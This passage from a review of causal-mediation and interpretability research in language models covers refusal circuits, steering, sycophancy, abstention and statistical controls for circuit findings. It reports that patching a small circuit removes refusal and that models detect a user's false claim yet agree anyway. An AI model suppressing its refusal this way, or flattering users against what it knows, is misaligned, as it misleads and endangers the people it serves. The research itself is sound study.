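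For refusal, they first removed the coordinate throughout the network and searched for earlier connections that restore it when kept at their clean values. A connected circuit with 699 of the 260,956 candidate connections (0.27%) recovered 98.8% of the coordinate. In the next test, they gave the 3,000 highest-scoring connections their values from the run without the coordinate, then restored only the coordinate itself, at one layer. The table gives the log-odds of refusing, measured at the end of 64 harmful prompts.

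| Intervention | Mean log-odds of refusing |
|---|---|
| **None** | 4.943 |
| **Three random circuits of the same size patched, one at a time** | 4.55 to 4.70 |
| **Selected circuit patched** | −9.734 |
| **Selected circuit patched, coordinate restored** | 4.099 |
| **Selected circuit patched, whole state of the layer restored** | 4.943 |

Patching the circuit lowers the log-odds by 14.677. Restoring one number per token recovers 13.833 (94.2%) of that drop, and restoring the whole state necessarily recovers all of it.

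The 94.2% is impressive, but it partly reflects the design. The inserted values came from a run without the refusal coordinate, and the experimenters chose the circuit because it carries that coordinate. The experiment shows that the damage passes almost entirely through one number per token, but a harmless request might also change other things. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu acknowledge this limit and do not claim that natural refusal is one-dimensional.

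The transmission circuit for refusal contains 4.1% of the later connections. When steering could act only through this circuit, it kept 93.4% of its effect on freely written answers. A random circuit of the same size transmitted none of the effect. Patching the selected circuit blocked the steering completely.

Dividing the search at the coordinate's layer also made it more efficient. A circuit assembled from an earlier and a later part had 10,699 connections and a faithfulness of 85.6%. A single search from input to output reached 71.1% with the same number of connections, and needed 21,605 connections to produce a connected circuit with faithfulness similar to the assembled one. In free generation, the assembled circuit refused 90.6% of harmful prompts, the single-search circuit of the same size refused 51.6%, and the full model refused 98.4%.

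Refusal may work differently in models that reason before they answer. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* distinguishes three directions in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B: one for harmfulness, one for whether the written reasoning fits the prompt, and one for refusal. The refusal direction best separates the two classes of activation, but its causal effect is brittle. The harmfulness direction shifts behaviour more smoothly.

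### Sycophancy does not reduce to one coordinate

For sycophancy, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu gave the model the same question with an instruction either to be sycophantic or not to be. This is a natural contrast because they changed the input and did not edit the activations. Switching instructions moved the stored-answer preference $M$ from 0.2508 to −0.1460, a total effect of 0.3968.

They then ran the model with the sycophantic instruction and inserted, at the answer positions, layer 20 activations from the other run. They swapped the coordinate along the sycophancy direction, everything perpendicular to it, or both.

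| What the experimenters replaced | Share of the total effect removed |
|---|---|
| **The sycophancy coordinate** | 29.73% |
| **The rest of the state** | 48.51% |
| **The whole state** | 80.80% |

The first two shares are separate noising effects, so they need not sum to the third. The normalisation step alone, which rescales the whole vector by its length, can make the effect of one part depend on the other. Here they sum to 78.24%, leaving a cross-interaction of only 2.56 percentage points. The two parts are close to additive on average, but the average could hide interactions with opposite signs on different questions.

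Replacing the whole state doesn't remove 100% of the effect either, probably because the experimenters replaced activations only at the answer's positions. Later layers can still attend directly to the instruction and the question, so part of the effect bypasses the answer's positions.

Although the coordinate's share is modest, steering along the same direction lowered the average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7 on a scale from 0 to 100. A circuit with 2,998 connections transmitted almost all of this effect, giving a score of 39.4 by itself. Blocking the circuit returned the score to 80.0.

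No comparably small circuit reproduced natural sycophancy. Patching a circuit of 9,776 connections, chosen from the contrast between instructions, cut the score from 82.0 to 20.4, but keeping only that circuit gave 27.4, so it was necessary but far from sufficient. Preserving most of the behaviour, with a score of 75.1, took 99,979 connections. These counts aren't strictly comparable with the steering circuit's, because that circuit covers only the later layers, but the difference is large.

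A toy model shows how a circuit can transmit the effect of steering without explaining the natural behaviour. Suppose that sycophancy is the sum of a coordinate $c$ and another quantity $o$. The sycophantic instruction sets $c = 0.3$ and $o = 0.7$, and the other instruction sets both to 0. Replacing $c$ alone removes 30% of the natural effect. Steering can lower $c$ by 1, which cancels the behaviour while $o$ stays at 0.7. The connections that read $c$ therefore transmit all of the steering effect but only 30% of the natural one. This can easily happen in real models, because steering often moves a coordinate further than any prompt does. In one experiment on Qwen, the shift was twice the difference between the two instructions.

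In that experiment, steering the prompt closed 54.5% of the gap in judged sycophancy, steering the answer closed 21.0%, and steering both closed 74.9%, almost exactly the sum. The two interventions used different directions and layers, so these results don't identify separate mechanisms for reading a prompt and writing an answer.

All these results come from one model. Its sycophancy was also a response to an explicit instruction, and following an instruction may involve more of the network than giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

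### Agreeing with a false claim

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studies that second kind of sycophancy. If a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the model agrees, the model may have missed the error, or it may have detected it and agreed anyway. Pandey looked for evidence in twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

Pandey first ranked attention heads by how much their output at the end of the prompt changes between two conditions. In the sycophancy contrast, the user states either a wrong or a correct opinion about a trivia question. In the contrast Pandey calls factual lying, the model reads true and false statements about other subjects. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 were the same in both rankings, when about one would be expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the two rankings shared between 40% and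 87% of their top heads.

The overlap is only correlational, but path patching gave stronger evidence. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 connections on one task had a correlation of 0.993 with their effects on the other. In Phi-4, connections from the shared heads restored 90% to 102% of the difference between clean and corrupted runs, while connections from other heads restored almost nothing.

Setting the shared heads' outputs to zero in Gemma-2-2B raised the rate of sycophantic answers from 28% to 81%, so these heads help the model resist a user's false claim. Accuracy at judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%, so other components must be enough for that task. The circuit is "shared" in that the heads respond to false statements in both tasks, but only resisting sycophancy depends on them. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy stayed at 50%, which is less informative because guessing could produce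 the same score on true-or-false questions.

Many of the same heads responded when users asked for agreement on matters of opinion, but their outputs pointed in a nearly perpendicular direction, so the heads apparently do more than detect disagreement. A search that only lists heads would miss this difference in direction.

At 70 billion parameters, the shared heads were no longer necessary, since replacing their outputs with averages did not have the expected effect. Pandey attributes this to redundancy in large models. Removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream still raised sycophancy by 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B, so the information in that direction affected the model's behaviour even though no small set of heads was necessary. Meta's update from Llama 3.1 to 3.3 cut sycophancy to about a tenth but left the shared heads in place, which suggests that training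 changed how the model uses their signal.

### Forbidden words

Some failures to follow instructions are easier to measure because the answer can be a single word. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions and told it not to use a particular word, for example asking for the capital of France but forbidding "Paris". The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when that word was unlikely even without the instruction, and in 44% when its probability without the instruction was at least 80%.

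The counterfactual prompt leaves out the prohibition. Rana copied the residual stream at the answer position from that run into the run with the prohibition, one layer at a time. When the model had obeyed the prohibition, the patch raised the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.07 at any layer up to 25, by 0.24 at layer 26 and by 0.38 at layer 27. When the model had disobeyed, the patch lowered the probability by up to 0.15.

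Layer 27 is the model's last, so a patch there reproduces the total effect. A patch at layer 25 removes whatever the prohibition has added to the answer position by that point, but the word's probability hardly recovers. The last two layers must therefore suppress the word again, presumably using information from the prohibition's own tokens.

The opposite sign in failures means that the prohibition had, on average, made the forbidden word more likely in the 125 failures tested. It doesn't show that those layers work in reverse. Rana chose this sample to cover all levels of the word's normal probability about equally, whereas most failures involve words that were already very likely. For those, the prohibition reduced the probability by only 0.19, compared with 0.90 when the model obeyed.

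The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this attention pattern does not provide a simpler explanation of the failures. The first version of the paper had not checked the successes. The prohibition raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes, which makes such an increase a better sign of failure.

### Confidence and abstaining

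A model can also decline to answer because it is unsure. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models multiple-choice questions, first with four options and then with a fifth for abstaining. In GPT-4o, confidence measured without the fifth option predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did. A 0.1 increase in confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 percentage points.

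One experiment tested for causation by steering Gemma 3 27B along the difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. The abstention rate fell from 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

They then tested two possible mediators of this effect, using regression in the style of medical mediation studies instead of patching. The first was the shift of probability from the abstain option to the real answers, and the second was a change in the model's policy, meaning how readily it abstains at a given level of confidence. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to the first and 26.2% to the second.

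These percentages are less reliable than the steering result. In the regression, the two indirect effects are −0.55 and −0.22, and the direct effect is −0.32. They sum to −1.09, but the total effect is only −0.82. Kumaran and colleagues explain that effects aren't additive in a logistic model. Dividing by the sum instead of the total effect gives shares of about 50%, 20% and 29%, so the direct effect is not negligible.

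The first mediator is also very close to the outcome. Gemma abstains when the abstain option is more probable than every real answer, and the mediator measures how the gap between these probabilities changes, so one would expect it to account for much of the effect. Patching the confidence direction between runs, as in the sycophancy experiment, would test more directly how much of the natural decision that direction mediates.

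### Conversation topic as a confounder

In all these contrasts, the two conditions may differ in more than the behaviour. Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) make this point about toxic language in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*. Political prompts may draw more toxic answers than other prompts, and they also activate components that respond to politics. Those components can then look responsible for toxicity even if they respond to every political prompt, whether or not the answer is toxic.

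Their remedy comes from medical statistics. They weight each example so that topic no longer predicts which prompt the model receives, then estimate each MLP's indirect effect from the weighted data. This requires only one ordinary run per prompt and no patching. The adjustment spread the estimated effects more evenly over the MLPs in Bloomz (1.7 billion parameters) and Phi-3-mini, so toxicity looked less localised, especially in Bloomz.

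The evidence is preliminary. The "topics" were three automatically formed clusters of prompts with similar toxicity rates (6.6% to 8.7% in Bloomz). Only 7.5% of Bloomz's answers and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's were toxic. The estimator also assumes that the same activations could occur with different prompts, but the prompt determines a network's activations. Fotouhi and colleagues reduce this problem by compressing prompts and activations to 25 dimensions each. They did not test whether disabling the identified MLPs reduces toxicity.

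In a patching experiment, the experimenter sets the activations and the topic can influence the output only through the prompt, so topic can't confound the experiment in quite the same way. The measured effect is real for the pair of prompts used. But if a toxic and a harmless prompt also differ in topic, the effect reflects both differences, and it would be a mistake to call the result a toxicity circuit.

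The studies above differ in how well they avoid this. The sycophancy contrasts keep the question or the wording of the prompt fixed. Comparing steered and unsteered runs also keeps the prompt fixed, but the steering vector may reflect a difference in topic if it was computed from harmful and harmless requests about different subjects.

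## Sampling error, controls and the use of results for editing

Patching measures the effect exactly for each pair of prompts, but researchers usually want the average effect over all sentences of some kind, or the set of components responsible for a behaviour. They have to estimate both from a sample of prompts, and a different sample would give a different average and perhaps a different set. This sampling error is easy to overlook because running the same prompts twice gives identical numbers.

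### How much circuits change

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured the exact effects of single connections in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With 100 prompts, the standard error would then be only 5% of the mean, so this variation isn't a serious problem by itself. For estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the same precision would take at least four times as many prompts.

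Selecting a circuit magnifies this variation, because a small change in a score can move a connection across the cut-off. Méloux and colleagues redrew their prompts 100 times with replacement and searched for a circuit each time with EAP-IG. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average index was 0.561, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. The average was 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. The lower figure for redrawn prompts is surprising, since a new dataset should differ from the original about as much as a redrawn one does.

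The settings of the search can matter even more. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, some settings produced circuits whose index with the median circuit was below 0.1. But many of these circuits were also poor. On the IOI task, they had 3 to 12 connections, and their answers differed from the full model's on 69% to 82% of prompts. A search that hasn't found a working circuit may well return a different circuit each time, so the figures could overstate how unstable good circuits are. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 redrawn samples.

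Some of the instability comes from how EAP-IG estimates effects. It multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient, as though the activation changed evenly between the two inputs. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) instead multiplies the gradient at each step between the inputs by the activation's change during that step. Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 1 in one step, where the gradient is 1, and from 1 to 3 in the next, where the gradient is 0. The true effect is 1. The new method gives $1 \times 1 + 0 \times 2 = 1$, while the average gradient gives $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$. In tests on four models, the new method's circuits were at least as stable as EAP-IG's when the prompts changed.

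Better estimates don't help if the model uses different connections for different sentence templates. Wu and colleagues searched for a circuit separately on each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups by template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits for templates that separate the subject from the verb should differ somewhat from circuits for templates that don't. IOI and the task with years also showed differences between templates, though Méloux and colleagues had found paraphrasing fairly harmless.

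An average over mixed templates can describe a circuit that the model never uses as a whole. In one case, a circuit that promoted plural verbs on one prompt promoted singular verbs on another when Wu and colleagues patched it. They infer that language models may be inherently hard to steer, but that goes well beyond their evidence, which is mostly about overlap between circuits.

They also consider variation in a circuit's faithfulness across individual prompts largely harmless. Faithfulness on a single prompt can be very inaccurate because the formula divides by the total effect. When the two inputs produce nearly the same output, the total effect is close to zero, and dividing by it turns even a tiny error into a very large one.

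### Findings in untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of the brain seemed to respond because the standard analysis they used tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar false findings about neural networks, including circuits and high-level algorithms that earlier studies seemed to find in random networks. The effective direction that Makelov and colleagues learned in an MLP with random weights is a similar case.

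The paper's own experiments use probes. On every layer of BERT, an early language model, a probe classified film reviews as positive or negative much better than chance. But probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights also did well, and no layer of the trained model gave results that were statistically distinguishable from theirs. For parts of speech, only the trained model's middle layers did better than the random copies. The words' embeddings already contain much of the information, and some of it remains after passing through random layers.

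Untrained models are harder to use as a control for activation patching. A random network can't solve the IOI task, so its total effect should be close to zero, and an effect measured as a share of that total would mean little. Comparing raw effects avoids this problem. The paper also lists another control, which is to randomise one block of a trained model.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which inputs and interventions the explanation covers, what kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measure its errors. They would then report the uncertainty and test the result against a stated alternative, such as a randomised network. If $T$ measures how well the explanation fits, and the same method gives $T_1, \dots, T_B$ on $B$ random networks, the p-value is

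$$p = \frac{1 + \text{the number of } T_b \text{ that are at least } T}{B + 1}.$$

Twenty random networks are enough for a test at the usual 5% level, since a result that beats all of them has $p = 1/21 \approx 0.048$.

More data can't settle every question, however. Suppose components $A$ and $B$ both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the model outputs 1 if either component does. A circuit with only $A$, only $B$ or both reproduces the output on every input, so more prompts can't distinguish the three circuits, but other interventions can. If the input is 0 and the experimenter sets $A$ to 1, the full model outputs 1, but the circuit with only $B$ predicts 0. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out the circuit with only $A$ in the same way. In a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the possible circuits.

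### The best of 144 useless heads

Searching over many components creates false findings even in a trained model. Suppose none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small has an average effect on some behaviour, but patching a head still raises the logit difference on some prompts and lowers it on others, with a standard deviation of 1. Each head's measured average effect on 100 prompts then has a standard error of 0.1.

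Most of the averages will be close to zero, but if the heads vary independently, the largest will typically be about 0.26. The usual 95% interval for that head runs from about 0.06 to 0.46, so the head looks effective, but its expected effect on 100 new prompts is zero.

About seven of the 144 heads would pass an ordinary 5% test by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 144, which raises the required effect from about 0.20 to 0.36. At most 5% of such experiments would then produce any false findings. Redrawing the 100 prompts for the head with the largest effect doesn't correct for chance findings, because every redrawn sample comes from the same prompts used to select that head.

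The common checks therefore answer different objections:

| Check | Objection it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompts that the search never used** | The set works only on the prompts that selected it | Whether it works with other templates |
| **Random sets of the same size, in similar layers** | Any patch this large would have the same effect | Whether another well-chosen set would do as well |
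| **Untrained or partly randomised models** | The method would find this in any such network | Whether several explanations fit the trained model |
| **Intervals from redrawn prompts** | The average depends on a few unusual prompts | Luck in choosing among many components |
| **Correction for the number of components** | The winner is the luckiest of many useless ones | Whether the effect is large enough to matter |

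Random controls can change how a result is interpreted. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that adding a direction associated with a particular action made an agent choose that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of the same length. Without the random control, this result might be mistaken for a weak effect specific to the action's direction.

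*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a study of whether an agent asks its user before acting, shows how to separate selection from testing. The experimenters chose the layer and strength of the intervention on training cases, then evaluated that choice once on untouched test cases. They repeated this in five model families. The depth at which the intervention began to work differed in each, so the layer number from one family would not have reliably indicated which layer to use in another.

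### Watching the results come in

An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the experimenter fixed the number of runs in advance. In practice, people check results as they arrive, stop when the evidence looks good and run more tests on whatever seems to be failing. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides intervals that remain valid when experimenters do this.

The tester first declares a distribution of prompts, a distribution $\Pi$ of interventions and a score between 0 and 1. For patching, the score can be the share of the lost logit difference that a patch restores. The target is the average score over both distributions. With $n$ runs fixed in advance and an error rate of $\delta$, a standard interval extends

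$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

on either side of the observed average. To allow a look after every run, Asiaee replaces $\delta$ at run $n$ with $6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$. These smaller error rates add up to $\delta$ over all possible runs, so the chance that any of the intervals ever misses the true average is at most $\delta$. The price is a wider interval. With 2,000 runs and an error rate of 5%, the margin grows from about 0.03 to 0.07.

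The scores need another adjustment when the tester chooses interventions adaptively. Suppose that $\Pi$ picks each of ten heads equally often, but head 7 has started to fail and the tester wants to examine it more closely. The tester can draw half the interventions from $\Pi$ and devote the other half to head 7, which then appears in 55% of runs while each other head appears in 5%. A plain average would give head 7 too much weight. Asiaee therefore multiplies each score by the head's intended frequency divided by its actual frequency, which is $0.10/0.55 \approx 0.18$ for head 7 and $0.10/0.05 = 2$ for the others. Each head then has a tenth of the expected total weight, as intended. The tester may change the sampling plan before any run, but not after seeing that run's score, and must still draw the prompts at random.

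Another method gives much narrower intervals when the scores vary little. It tests each possible average $m$ with an imaginary gambler, who starts with 1 unit of money and bets before every run on whether the score will fall above or below $m$. If $m$ is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The interval excludes every $m$ for which the gambler has reached 20 units.

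On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, restoring a circuit of 13 heads recovered an average of 97.2% of the lost logit difference. The betting method needed 102 runs to establish a recovery of at least 90%, compared with 1,875 for the simpler interval. Establishing the same threshold for a circuit of three name movers took 110 runs. This precise estimate doesn't show that the name movers are necessary, since their backups can replace them.

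The scores can mislead when effects are small, because Asiaee counts negative recovery as 0 and anything above full recovery as 1. If a patch recovers 10% on half the prompts and −10% on the other half, its true average is zero but its average score is 0.05. A useless head could therefore be certified as having positive recovery. Adaptive sampling also doesn't always save time. In one test on an image classifier, it needed 131 runs to certify a good result that random sampling certified in 64, though it was more useful for finding failures. A tester who compares many heads still has to divide the error rate among them. Asiaee also stresses that certifying a result on a chosen measure doesn't show that the measure captures the right mechanism.

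### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

If a localisation passes all these checks, the obvious next step is to change the model at that location. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to apply ROME, their method for rewriting a fact by editing the weights of one MLP layer.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing helps identify which layer to edit, using 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit there, measured as the share of the possible rise in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the default for ROME, and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only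 94.8%.

Those percentages are hard to interpret because ROME's scores varied so little. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. The variance explained by the choice of layer probably comes largely from failures at the end of the network. But the result also held across other editing methods. Hase and colleagues tried four methods on five versions of the problem, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The relationship between tracing and editing success was strongest when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject, which is almost the same task as causal tracing.

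Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. There may therefore be many places where new weights can change the answer, whereas tracing measures where the existing information travels.

Later work gives localisation a more limited role. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the components that look up a fact from those that later extract it for the output. If an edit changes only the extraction, someone might still recover the fact by another route, so the paper hypothesises that editing the lookup stage is more robust. *LACUNA* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that targeting localised parameters did not cause better unlearning, but notes that such tests are usually run without independently knowing where the information is stored. Its testbed fixes the storage location before the model is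 trained on the data.

Localisation can also help with coarse choices of token or layer. Tracing pointed to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better there on average than at other tokens. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found that the layers where patching best recovers a task overlap substantially with the best layers for steering with function vectors. In Llama's base model, for instance, they were layers 12 to 18.

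### Beyond facts

Asiaee (2026), in *Specialist Mediators*, tested the same assumption on fine-tuning. Asiaee patched activations from a fine-tuned 410-million-parameter Pythia model into the original model, on the same prompts, and measured the log-probability of the reference answer. Patching just five of the 408 heads and MLPs recovered 93% of the improvement on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 103% on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, patching five components recovered only 34%.

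These components probably don't carry much expertise. The fine-tuned model scored at about chance level on MMLU and output "yes" for 99.7% of the PubMedQA questions. Much of the improvement came from learning when to stop, since the token that ends the answer accounted for 89% of the gain on MMLU and at least 60% on PubMedQA.

Asiaee then trained small add-ons called adapters in selected layers of the original model, always with the same number of trainable weights. The table gives the average loss, where lower is better.

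| Where the adapters were | GSM8K | MMLU | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Layers chosen by patching** | 1.310 | 0.727 | 1.178 |
| **Random layers** | 1.278 | 0.730 | 1.192 |
| **All layers, with smaller updates** | 1.227 | 0.727 | 1.296 |

Patching gave no clear advantage. It did worse than random choice on GSM8K, and its lead on the other two was smaller than the variation between training runs. One reason may be that an adapter has to learn to produce activations that a patch simply inserts. Asiaee expresses this as a bound on the adapter's expected loss:

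$$\text{adapter's loss} \le \text{fine-tuned model's loss} + L\,(\delta_{\text{patch}} + \varepsilon).$$

Here $\delta_{\text{patch}}$ is the average distance between the outputs of the patched and fine-tuned models, $\varepsilon$ is how closely an adapter can imitate the patched model, and $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the outputs. Good localisation reduces only $\delta_{\text{patch}}$. However, the comparison is not entirely fair to patching, because Asiaee chose the layers by their attention heads even though MLPs usually ranked highest.

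Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied longer calculations in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and does the rest correctly. They tested five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on determinants and integration by parts. To locate the error, they converted the residual stream after each layer into logits and found the layer where the wrong sign's lead was greatest. In every model and task, this lead peaked in the last quarter of the network for 70% to 100% of the clear errors.

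Agarwal and colleagues then subtracted a "minus" direction at selected late layers. Among new cases with a wrongly written minus, this changed the sign in 13 of 14 integration errors in Llama-3.3-70B, but in only about 4% of Phi-4's errors on either task. Phi-4's errors were among the most consistently late, at 97% and 100% on the two tasks. On determinants, its wrong sign had a median lead of 17.8 logits, to which about 15 layers contributed. Removing the contributions of the top 15 lowered the lead by only 1.34 logits. The researchers had fixed their predictions before scoring the new cases, including that the subtraction would rarely work in Phi-4, and 23 of 29 held.

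Even where steering worked, it didn't specifically repair errors. In Llama, the direction encodes "minus" whether or not a minus sign is correct, so subtracting it also broke 95% of the correct minus signs in determinants, while leaving all 72 correct plus signs unchanged.

This is a weaker test of mediation analysis than the title suggests, because Agarwal and colleagues located the sign by reading logits rather than by patching. A late peak is also unsurprising for a token the model is about to write. Nearly every case peaked late, so a late peak could hardly predict which model would respond. The number of contributing layers and the size of the lead were more informative.

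A small trial of the intended intervention may be even more useful. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) tried to predict the effects of steering from several kinds of measurement. Static localisation added little to the predictions. The response to a weak dose of steering best predicted the effects of stronger doses, and this held in three base models.
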